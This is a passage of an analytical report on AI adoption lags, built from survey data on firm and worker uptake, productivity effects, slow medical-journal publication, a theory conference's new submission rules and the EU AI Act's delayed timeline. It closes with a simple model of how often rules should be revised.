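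The main argument for faster growth is that AI will speed up the research that improves it. Greenblatt thinks this speedup could become substantial when models can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Another argument is that each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last, because someone who can manage a project for several months already has most of the skills needed to manage one for several years. By Greenblatt's account, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, saw about a 35% chance that this effect would make time horizons double twice as fast as the 170-day trend before models reached month-long tasks, while Greenblatt put the chance at 10 to 15%. They also disagreed about how long it would then take to fully automate research engineering, for which Greenblatt's median estimate was about two years.

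The expert panel was divided too. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert in 2025 gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario, in which AI stays close to its 2025 abilities until 2030, and 23% to a "rapid" one. The gains of 2026 have already made the slow scenario hard to defend. The percentages are difficult to interpret because the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid would give almost the same answer as one who thought rapid progress had a one-in-four chance.

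## Surveys of how fast firms and workers take up AI and change skills

Most famous predictions about AI at work were too early, even though models improved faster than most forecasters expected. This is partly because of adaptation lag, the time between AI becoming able to do something and people or institutions adjusting to it. To measure this lag, researchers need the date when a model could first do a task and a later date when a stated share of firms used AI for it, reorganised their work around it, or gained from it. These three end points can be years apart.

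### One task and several lags

ChatGPT could draft and edit routine business text, if imperfectly, when it launched in November 2022. Three years later, the US Census Bureau asked businesses how they used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. A summary of the same research by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) adds that writing or editing was the most common use of generative AI, at 85%. If the 85% applies to all of those firms, workers in about a fifth of US firms were using AI to write, so reaching that share took at most about three years. Reaching half of firms will take longer, but how much longer is unknown.

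Surveys rarely ask whether a firm has reorganised or profited because it used AI for a particular task. For those stages, the table therefore uses answers about AI in general, from surveys of different groups of people.

| Stage | Date | Months after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 21% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year | 2023 | 13 or fewer |
| Half of US employees do | February 2026 | 39 |
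| About 28% of people at companies that use AI report fundamentally redesigned workflows | May–June 2026 | About 42 |
| 37% of people surveyed at companies worldwide credit AI with some effect on profit | May–June 2026 | About 42 |
| Half of US employees use AI daily | Not by August 2026 | More than 45 |

The starting date is also a matter of judgment. If "able to do the work" means at least matching a professional half the time on GDPval, AI became able to do it sometime between May 2024 and February 2026. Half of employees were already using AI by the end of that period, so the lag in use would be less than two years.

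Estimates of adoption lags for recent tools also tend to be too short, because slow adopters haven't adopted yet. Suppose half of all firms take up any new tool after one year and the other half after five. A researcher who studies a two-year-old tool will find that every adopter took one year, and may conclude that firms now take up tools faster than they used to.

### Three surveys that repeat their questions

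| | Census Bureau | Gallup | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | US businesses with employees | US employees | People at all levels of organisations in 97 countries |
| Responses | About 20,000 every two weeks | About 23,000 a quarter | 1,719 in 2026 |
| What counts as use | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | AI in one's own role at least a few times a year | Regular use of AI in at least one business function |
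| Earlier result | 18% (December 2025) | 45% (August 2025) | 88% (2025) |
| Latest result | 25% (late 2026) | 53% (August 2026) | 89% (mid-2026) |

The Census Bureau surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, contacting each one every 12 weeks for a year. Only about 10% respond. Until November 2025 it asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot only for emails could reasonably answer no. The new question covers any business function. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that use under the old question grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. By December, under the new question, the figure was 18%. Most of that increase must come from the change in wording. In manufacturing, for instance, the new question raised reported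 use by 159%.

The series under the new question is short, but AI use has clearly risen. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that it has since reached 25.0%.

Businesses also say whether they expect to use AI within six months, so their predictions can be compared with actual use. The technology news site TechInformed describes government research showing that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. Businesses now slightly underestimate their uptake, with the latest share 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months earlier.

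Gallup surveys a random sample of employees online and asks how often they use AI in their role. *How Americans are using AI at work* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) gives the first result, 21% in 2023. The later figures come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Survey | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
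|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Autumn 2025 | 46% | About 25% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

In the year to August 2026, the share of employees who use AI at all rose by 8 points, or about a sixth. The share who use it daily rose by 6 points from a much lower base, an increase of 60%. Recent growth has come more from existing users using AI more often than from new users, so a survey that measures only whether people use AI would miss much of it.

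The consulting firm McKinsey asks about AI's effect on profit as well as its use. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, down from 39% in the previous year's report (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). With samples of this size, the 2-point fall could easily be due to chance, and chance could also have hidden a small real rise. Meanwhile, the share of organisations expanding AI across the business, beyond experiments and pilots, rose from 38% to 44%.

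A share like this wouldn't change if a company's gain grew from 1% of profit to 4%. But the share of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of profit and call its impact significant also stayed at about 6%, so large gains didn't become noticeably more common in a year when models improved quickly.

### Why one survey finds 18% and another 78%

At the end of 2025, Allen compared three American surveys. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and about 78% of the workforce worked for a firm that used AI. These figures measure different quantities. Large firms use AI more and employ a disproportionate share of workers, so counting workers instead of firms raises the figure. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only about 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56%.

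Allen considers such differences in samples and units the biggest reason for the gap, but they can't be the only big one. When the Census researchers weighted their results by employment, the figure rose from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below 78%. The 78% figure comes from a survey of senior business leaders, who may know more about what their firm does and may also feel pressure to report that it uses AI. Census respondents may still think the question refers to substantial use, because it used to.

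The Census figures also look low beside what workers report. Firms employing 41% of the workforce report that some of their workers use AI, while in the survey of workers, 41% say they use it themselves. Both could be right only if practically everyone in those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. The two surveys cover slightly different groups of workers, but many firms probably don't know whether their staff use AI. About one in ten Census respondents answers "do not know", and others who don't know may answer no.

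McKinsey's 89% is higher still because more than a third of its respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and because an organisation counts as using AI if it does so in just one business function. Such differences matter little for measuring the rate of change as long as a survey keeps its sample and question the same. But trends can also conflict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one repeated survey shows use at work falling, while Gallup and another show it rising towards half of workers. A rise is more likely, since two of the three surveys show one.

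### Use and benefit

Surveys show reasonably well when AI use spread, because people know whether they used a chatbot this week. They are much worse at showing when the benefits arrived. In Gallup's survey of May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. In McKinsey's survey, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, more than twice the share who saw any effect on profit.

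Part of that gap may come from people misjudging how much time a tool saves them. Workers may also use the saved time to write longer reports or finish the day earlier. Profit is a poor measure of benefit in a competitive industry. If every accounting firm cuts its costs by 5% and then lowers its fees by the same amount, the clients gain and no firm reports higher profits.

In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a Census Bureau presentation, Jarmin (2026) points out that firms that adopt AI tend to perform better, but that surveys can't easily show whether AI is the reason. Successful firms also have more money to spend on new tools. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) classified the content of organisations' ChatGPT messages, which shows in detail what people use the product for but not what the resulting work was worth. To find out when AI began to benefit firms, researchers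 would have to link records like these to each firm's output over several years, ideally with some firms getting access later than others for reasons unrelated to their performance.

Effects on employment have also come more slowly than managers expected. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had, and 39% expected it to in the following year. In the Census survey, by contrast, firms have lately underestimated how many of them would use AI.

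Announced job cuts are too erratic to fill the gap. Lichtenberg cites a count in which American employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI's abilities can't have changed nearly that much in five months, so the numbers must largely reflect a few big announcements and the reasons companies choose to give.

### What holds firms back

Reliability is the most immediate obstacle, because in some jobs checking a model's answers takes nearly as long as doing the work. AI can also make work worse when people use it on tasks beyond its abilities. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that adoption doesn't guarantee higher productivity, cites a 2023 experiment in which people using AI on such tasks were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate. A company that can't tell in advance which tasks those are has good reason to adopt AI slowly. Better models reduce this problem,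 so it is the part of the lag that should shrink as test scores rise.

Reorganisation depends less on how good the model is. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026) is a case study of one organisation that was restructuring. One employee compared AI to "having lots of consultants working for you", while another saw little use for it in their job. A better model would help the first employee at once, but would help the second only if someone changed what the job involved. In Gallup's August 2026 survey, 49% of employees said their organisation had introduced AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for using it.

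Redesigning work costs money before it earns any, so productivity dips before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) traces the idea to Brynjolfsson and colleagues in 2021. For example, a firm whose 100 employees produce 100 units a year might assign ten of them to spend a year redesigning the work around AI, reducing output to 90. If the new process makes everyone 15% more productive, output then rises to 115. A survey in the first year would find that AI had made the firm less productive, although the firm would recover the lost output within another year.

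The best-known precedent is the electric motor. Many factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came decades later, mostly in the 1920s, once factories had given each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the flow of work. The motors had been good enough for years, but factories took a long time to replace the buildings and habits that went with steam.

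There is less evidence of a J-curve for AI. Jarmin notes that McElheran et al. (2025) found one in American manufacturing. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large companies at an early stage of adoption were 1% to 3% less profitable than non-adopters, while those that had embedded AI deeply were about 6% more profitable. This pattern fits a J-curve, but the study compares different firms rather than following the same ones over time, so the deep adopters may have been more profitable all along. It also found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee, which a productivity gain should raise.

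*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms that had already built up the systems and staff for remote work were better placed to adopt generative AI. If so, the lag in adoption depends partly on choices firms made before ChatGPT existed, which helps explain why it varies so much between companies that can all buy the same model. Running costs are a newer constraint, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said these costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

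Regulation can set a minimum time no matter how good the technology is. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Even if discovery were instant, the total would still be eight years, and reducing it further would require changing the trials with a regulator's agreement.

### Do organisations set the pace?

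The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that obstacles like these matter more than the models do. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of new methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt them, and their spread through the economy. Each stage can only move so fast, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will set the pace. They don't treat the obstacles as permanent. Where clinical trials are the bottleneck, for example, they want researchers to ask how to make drug testing faster.

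Generative AI has spread faster in the United States than the internet or the personal computer did. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer after three. Bick, Blandin and Deming conclude in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that generative AI has also spread faster at work than the PC did. In an earlier version of the paper they wrote only "as fast as", so the gap appears narrower at work than in overall use.

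The comparison with PCs also favours AI because AI was much easier to start using. A PC cost weeks of wages, while ChatGPT was a free website for people who already had a computer and a connection, so trying it once showed less commitment than buying a PC did. In Stanford's figures for May 2026, 62% of adults used generative AI, but only a quarter of those users, or about 16% of adults, used it every day.

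The surveys allow a rough test of whether better models are the main force behind adoption. If they are, adoption should have sped up along with them. In log-odds, the share of firms using AI rose by 0.56 in the year to September 2025 under the old Census question, and by 0.42 in about 11 months of 2026 under the new one. In Gallup's survey, any use rose by about 1.1 between 2023 and August 2025, or roughly half a point a year. In the following year, any use rose by 0.32 and daily use by 0.54. None of these series shows an acceleration like the one in METR's time horizons. The change in the Census question makes the first comparison unreliable, and growth in any use naturally slows once the most eager half of workers have started. Still, the pattern fits the view that something other than the models limits how fast they spread.

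The evidence fits the longer forecast of decades less well. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown faster than nearly everyone predicted, so some customers must be using much more AI than is suggested by surveys that ask only whether respondents use it at all. Software is changing particularly fast. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. Companies usually change what they buy only once they think the alternative works. Organisations may be slow to adopt AI on average but still change within a year or two where the work is easy to check and few rules restrict AI use.

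### Skills that may not last

Job adverts are one way to track which skills employers want. *Organizational Technology Ladders* measured whether a firm had adopted AI by looking for mentions of generative AI skills and tools in its adverts. Adverts are a sensible way to date when a firm starts looking for people with these skills, but a weak measure of the skills its workforce has. A firm may train its existing staff without ever advertising for AI skills, or may add "experience with AI tools" to every advert because its competitors do.

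Training is harder to measure, because someone has to decide how much is needed. The Census Bureau now asks businesses whether using AI has led them to train staff or change workflows, and about half of McKinsey's respondents say AI has helped them develop new skills, but neither survey tests those skills. Gallup finds that employees who strongly agree that their manager supports the use of AI are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. Managers may be more supportive in jobs where AI is already useful, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of encouragement or training.

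Experiments may overstate what untrained workers gain from AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist who writes as aleximas points out that participants in controlled studies are often told to use the tool and shown how. Employees who get a login and no instruction lack that help. If this explains much of the gap between experiments and company results, part of the lag comes from a shortage of training, which employers could fix faster than they could redesign a business.

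What they should teach is less clear, because the tools keep changing. No study seems to have followed the same workers through a change of model to see which of their skills still help. Retests of GPT-4 suggest that a skill can stop helping with a particular kind of problem within about three months. Telling the model to think step by step helped it with prime numbers in March 2023 but made no difference by June.

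A technique that takes 20 hours to learn and saves an hour a week has to stay useful for 20 weeks to make up for the time spent learning it. OpenAI has recently replaced the model behind ChatGPT every seven to nine weeks, so the technique would have to keep working through at least two replacements. Many probably do, since most updates change a product only slightly. But an employer choosing a course would be safer with one that teaches skills that don't depend on the wording of a prompt, such as describing a task completely or spotting a wrong answer in one's own field. Learning to spot wrong answers takes years of doing the work, and few people will get that practice if AI does most of the work that beginners used to learn on.

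## How long schools, researchers and lawmakers take to respond

Schools, journals and parliaments take from about one year to more than seven to adapt to new AI capabilities. Unlike an employer, who can change a training course at any time, they mostly follow set schedules. A university sets exam rules for a whole year, a journal waits for its reviewers, and a parliament has to agree on a text and then give people time to comply.

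### Students first, then exams

The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveys UK undergraduates each year about their use of AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) and *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) report the results.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in at least one way | 66% | 92% | 95% |
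| Use generative AI for assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| Say AI has changed how they are assessed | 32% | 56% | 65% |

The last row understates the change between the first two editions. In 2024, 32% of students had noticed a change in assessment, but 23% had noticed only a little, which leaves 9% who had noticed more. The later surveys asked whether students agreed that assessment had changed "a lot". Some of the rise from 9% to 56% may come from the new wording, because people tend to agree with survey statements.

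About half of students were using AI for assessed work by the 2024 edition of Freeman's survey, and about half reported big changes in assessment one edition later. Universities were therefore roughly a year behind their students. The later edition came out in February 2025, so most students had noticed big changes within 27 months of ChatGPT's launch.

Student surveys are an imperfect measure of how universities responded, though. Third-year students in the latest survey, in December 2025, had started in autumn 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch. Few respondents had taken a university exam before the launch, so they had little to compare their own exams with. Universities' own records of when they changed each rule, and how many lecturers they trained, would show more accurately when they responded.

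Universities could change exams this quickly partly because staff already knew how to run traditional supervised ones. During the pandemic, many universities had replaced these with 24-hour papers that students wrote at home. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that worries about AI pushed more universities back to supervised exams.

Teaching has changed more slowly. In the 2026 edition, 68% of students called AI skills essential, but only 48% said their teaching staff were helping them develop them for their careers. The share who felt encouraged by their university to use AI rose from 28% to 36% in a year. Stephenson and Armstrong want universities to give staff both training and the time to use it. They describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Students who had an AI tool and feedback from lecturers did best, while those who had only the tool did worst and were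 the most confident.

A new curriculum also takes years to reach graduates. If a university needs one year to approve a revised three-year degree, the first students to complete it will graduate four years after the revision began. Students who started a three-year degree in autumn 2022 were in their first term when ChatGPT was released, and by the time they graduated, o3 was earning top grades in law exams.

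### Medical studies of models that companies have replaced

Researchers can test a new model within days of its release, but their results may take years to appear. The table gives the gap between release and publication for three medical exam studies from 2026. The one not discussed earlier is *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, in which Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of ChatGPT a final exam from a South Korean medical school.

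| Study | Published | Model tested | Released | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figueiredo and colleagues | January 2026 | ChatGPT 3.5 | November 2022 | 38 |
| | | Bard | March 2023 | 34 |
| | | ChatGPT 4.0 | March 2023 | 34 |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 7 |
| Baskaran and colleagues | July 2026 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 40 |
| Kim and colleagues | August 2026 | ChatGPT 3.5 | November 2022 | 45 |
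| | | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 41 |

The median gap is 38 months, but three hand-picked studies can't show how common such delays are. Some researchers test newer models. The neurology study by Almomani and colleagues, also from 2026, included ChatGPT-5, which was at most 16 months old. The gaps for GPT-4 are upper limits, because OpenAI kept updating the model behind that name. Figueiredo and colleagues date ChatGPT 4.0 from April 2024, when they say it became free to use. Counted from that date, the gap is 21 months.

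Much of the delay came after the testing. Baskaran and colleagues ran their last test in December 2024, when GPT-4 was 21 months old, and published 19 months later. Kim and colleagues had a professor check their questions in January 2024. If they tested the models at about that time, GPT-4 was ten months old, and analysis, writing and publication took another 31 months. Their article, published in August 2026, still describes 3.5 as the free version of ChatGPT and 4.0 as the paid one.

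Reviews and guidelines based on such studies add to the delay. If a review takes a year to publish and a medical body takes another year to write a guideline from it, doctors will be reading advice based on GPT-4 more than five years after its release. Pooling the results makes this worse, because the average may not match the performance of any model tested, let alone a current one. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 got 57% of Kim and colleagues' questions right at the first attempt and GPT-4 got 88%, which gives an average of 72%.

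A guideline based on outdated evidence might warn doctors about mistakes that models no longer make and omit new ones. It might also reassure them about a product whose maker has since replaced the model with a cheaper one. Kim and colleagues conclude that both models "can be considered reliable" tools, and a hurried reader could easily assume that this applies to ChatGPT today.

Figueiredo and colleagues partly solved this problem. Their two original chatbots were obsolete by the end of the study, so they ran the same questions on newer versions, which cut the smallest gap to seven months. Journals could ask researchers to do such a rerun before publication and to state the test date and exact model in the abstract. Review articles could then group results by the model's release date instead of averaging them, and the old results would still be useful as a baseline.

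### A conference that rewrote its rules in a year

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science. For 2026, STOC's *General Information* told authors to leave their names off their papers so that reviewers wouldn't know who had written them. For 2027, authors must put their names on their papers and make them public before the deadline, and nobody may appear on more than five. One author of each paper must also explain it in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

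STOC's organisers justified the new policies by arguing that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. They feared a flood of submissions and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. The two previous editions had each drawn about 800 papers, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions.

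Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at the machine-learning conference ICLR. More people may be working on machine learning, but that poorly explains growth at a theory conference, especially one whose submissions had been flat the year before. If three of the STOC committee's 99 members read each paper, each member has to read about 50 papers, up from 24 at the old number of submissions.

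The video rule doesn't require anyone to detect AI-written text. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it, and because submissions are public, reviewers can do so without breaking confidentiality. However, an author could memorise an explanation that a model wrote, and a recording does not expose this as live questions would. STOC's video instructions also let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, which could penalise nervous speakers with good proofs.

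No one knows yet whether the rules work. Submissions doubled despite the five-paper limit, but they might have grown more without it. The organisers describe the rules as experiments and plan to keep the ones that help.

Conferences can experiment with their rules because a committee can vote on them for one edition and reverse them for the next. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) now allows it if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the work. Every 2027 submission to AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, receives an AI-generated review of its factual correctness. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, wants the field to go further and reconsider the separate purposes of conferences, journals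 and online archives.

Public submission also removes the delay that affects the medical studies. Anyone can read a STOC paper by the November deadline, three months before the committee decides whether to accept it. Medical journals have more reason for caution, because patients may act on a result that reviewers would have rejected. That risk seems smaller for a study of a chatbot's exam performance than for a drug trial.

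### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (a timeline of the law) and the European Commission's *AI Act*.

| Date | Step | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
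| May 2023 | The Commission requests technical standards | GPT-4 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| February 2025 | Eight bans take effect | o1 |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models take effect | GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk rules | Gemini 3 Pro |
| July 2026 | The delay becomes law | Claude Fable 5 |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban takes effect | GPT-6 Astra |
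| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect | |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products take effect | |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Its proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, but the Parliament and the member states' governments added one during the negotiations. The parts of the Act that regulate uses depend less on the technology. For example, software that sorts job applications counts as high-risk whichever model runs it.

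In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Parliament and Council blame the delay to the high-risk rules on late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities, not on AI having outgrown the rules. The law presumes that a company following the standards complies with the matching requirements. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what a requirement such as adequate accuracy means.

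Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request, and the rest are still in development. Over roughly the same period, METR's longest measured time horizon for a public model went from a few minutes to 27 hours, though the two figures come from different tasks. Legislators often leave technical detail to standards so that experts can update it without changing the law, but in this case the detail took longer to write than the law did.

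The amendment gave companies 16 more months for stand-alone systems, such as exam-marking software, and 12 more for AI built into products such as medical devices. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This rewarded companies that had gambled on a delay, since those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

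Some systems will escape the rules for longer. A company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Most AI products change often, so the exemption may be short for many of them, but it gives companies a reason to keep an old design when a better one is available.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only postponed the underlying problem, which in her view is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who supports the requirements could also object to the delay, because people whose job applications go through such software will wait another 16 months for protection.

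The EU can also act fairly quickly. It passed the amendment less than eight months after the European Commission proposed it in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect just over a year after the proposal, whereas the first eight bans took almost four years. Adding one ban to an existing list is a much smaller job than writing the whole law, and few legislators wanted to defend "nudification" apps.

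### Faster revision and stable rules

The table compares these response times with METR's slowest published trend, a doubling of time horizons every 7 months.

| Response | Months | Growth in time horizons over that many months |
|---|---|---|
| A conference replaces its rules between editions | 12 | 3.3 times |
| Most UK students report big changes in assessment after ChatGPT's launch | At most 27 | 14 times |
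| Kim and colleagues' results for GPT-4 appear after its release | 41 | 58 times |
| The first AI Act standard appears after the Commission's request | 41 | 58 times |
| The AI Act goes from proposal to full effect | 87 | 5,500 times |

A rule doesn't become obsolete in proportion to the growth in time horizons, and the last row assumes that the trend continues to 2028. Still, a rule that takes seven years can't depend on the details of what models could do at the time of its first draft.

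Revising rules more often has costs of its own. Students need to know the exam rules before they start a course, and companies need time to redesign products. Suppose each revision costs C, in retraining, legal advice and confusion. Suppose also that an outdated rule does no harm at first, but that its monthly harm grows by k every month until the next revision. Over T months the harm adds up to about kT²/2, so the average monthly cost of revision and harm together is

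C/T + kT/2.

The best interval between revisions is T = √(2C/k), where C is the cost of one revision and k is the rate at which harm from an outdated rule grows. If the best interval is 24 months and AI begins to change twice as fast, k doubles and the interval falls only to about 17 months. A rule that costs four times as much to revise should stay in place twice as long. Yearly revisions can therefore suit a conference but be too frequent for a product law that covers a continent. If the harm grows faster than linearly, as it might while AI progress is accelerating, the intervals should be shorter.

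The AI Act already puts this idea into practice by requiring regular reviews of its list of banned uses. Companies know in advance when a scheduled review might change a rule, so it disrupts them less than an amendment that arrives six days before a deadline. But reopening a law can also weaken it. The 2026 amendment, for example, replaced companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support that understanding.

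Lawmakers could instead write a rule that applies automatically once a model reaches a certain score on a capability test. But revising the test can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Suppose a law had covered every model with a time horizon above three hours. GPT-5 was below that limit on METR's old test and above it on the revised one, so the law would have started to apply to GPT-5 in January 2026 because METR had changed its tasks. Writing one version of the test into the law would prevent this, but only until the best models saturated that version. Using a score to trigger a prompt review by people is safer than using it to impose the obligations automatically.

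Such a trigger works only if someone keeps testing. The OECD's two rounds of expert ratings on adult skills were five years apart, which is too long a gap. A yearly round that kept some questions unchanged would give education ministries a measured trend in time for each year's decisions about exams.

Developing standards faster would address the cause of the AI Act's delay. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the European Commission's October 2026 proposals to speed up standards development and give smaller companies more say in it. The two aims may conflict, because drafts usually take longer when more people have to agree on them.

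Some rules need little revision because they don't depend on what AI can do. A supervised exam without AI works the same way however capable the best model is, and so would a live interview in which authors explain their proof. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that universities combine AI-free assessments with others that expect students to use AI. The second kind will need constant attention, because an assignment that takes a student and this year's model a week might take next year's model an afternoon. Lecturers should try these assignments on current models each year before setting them.
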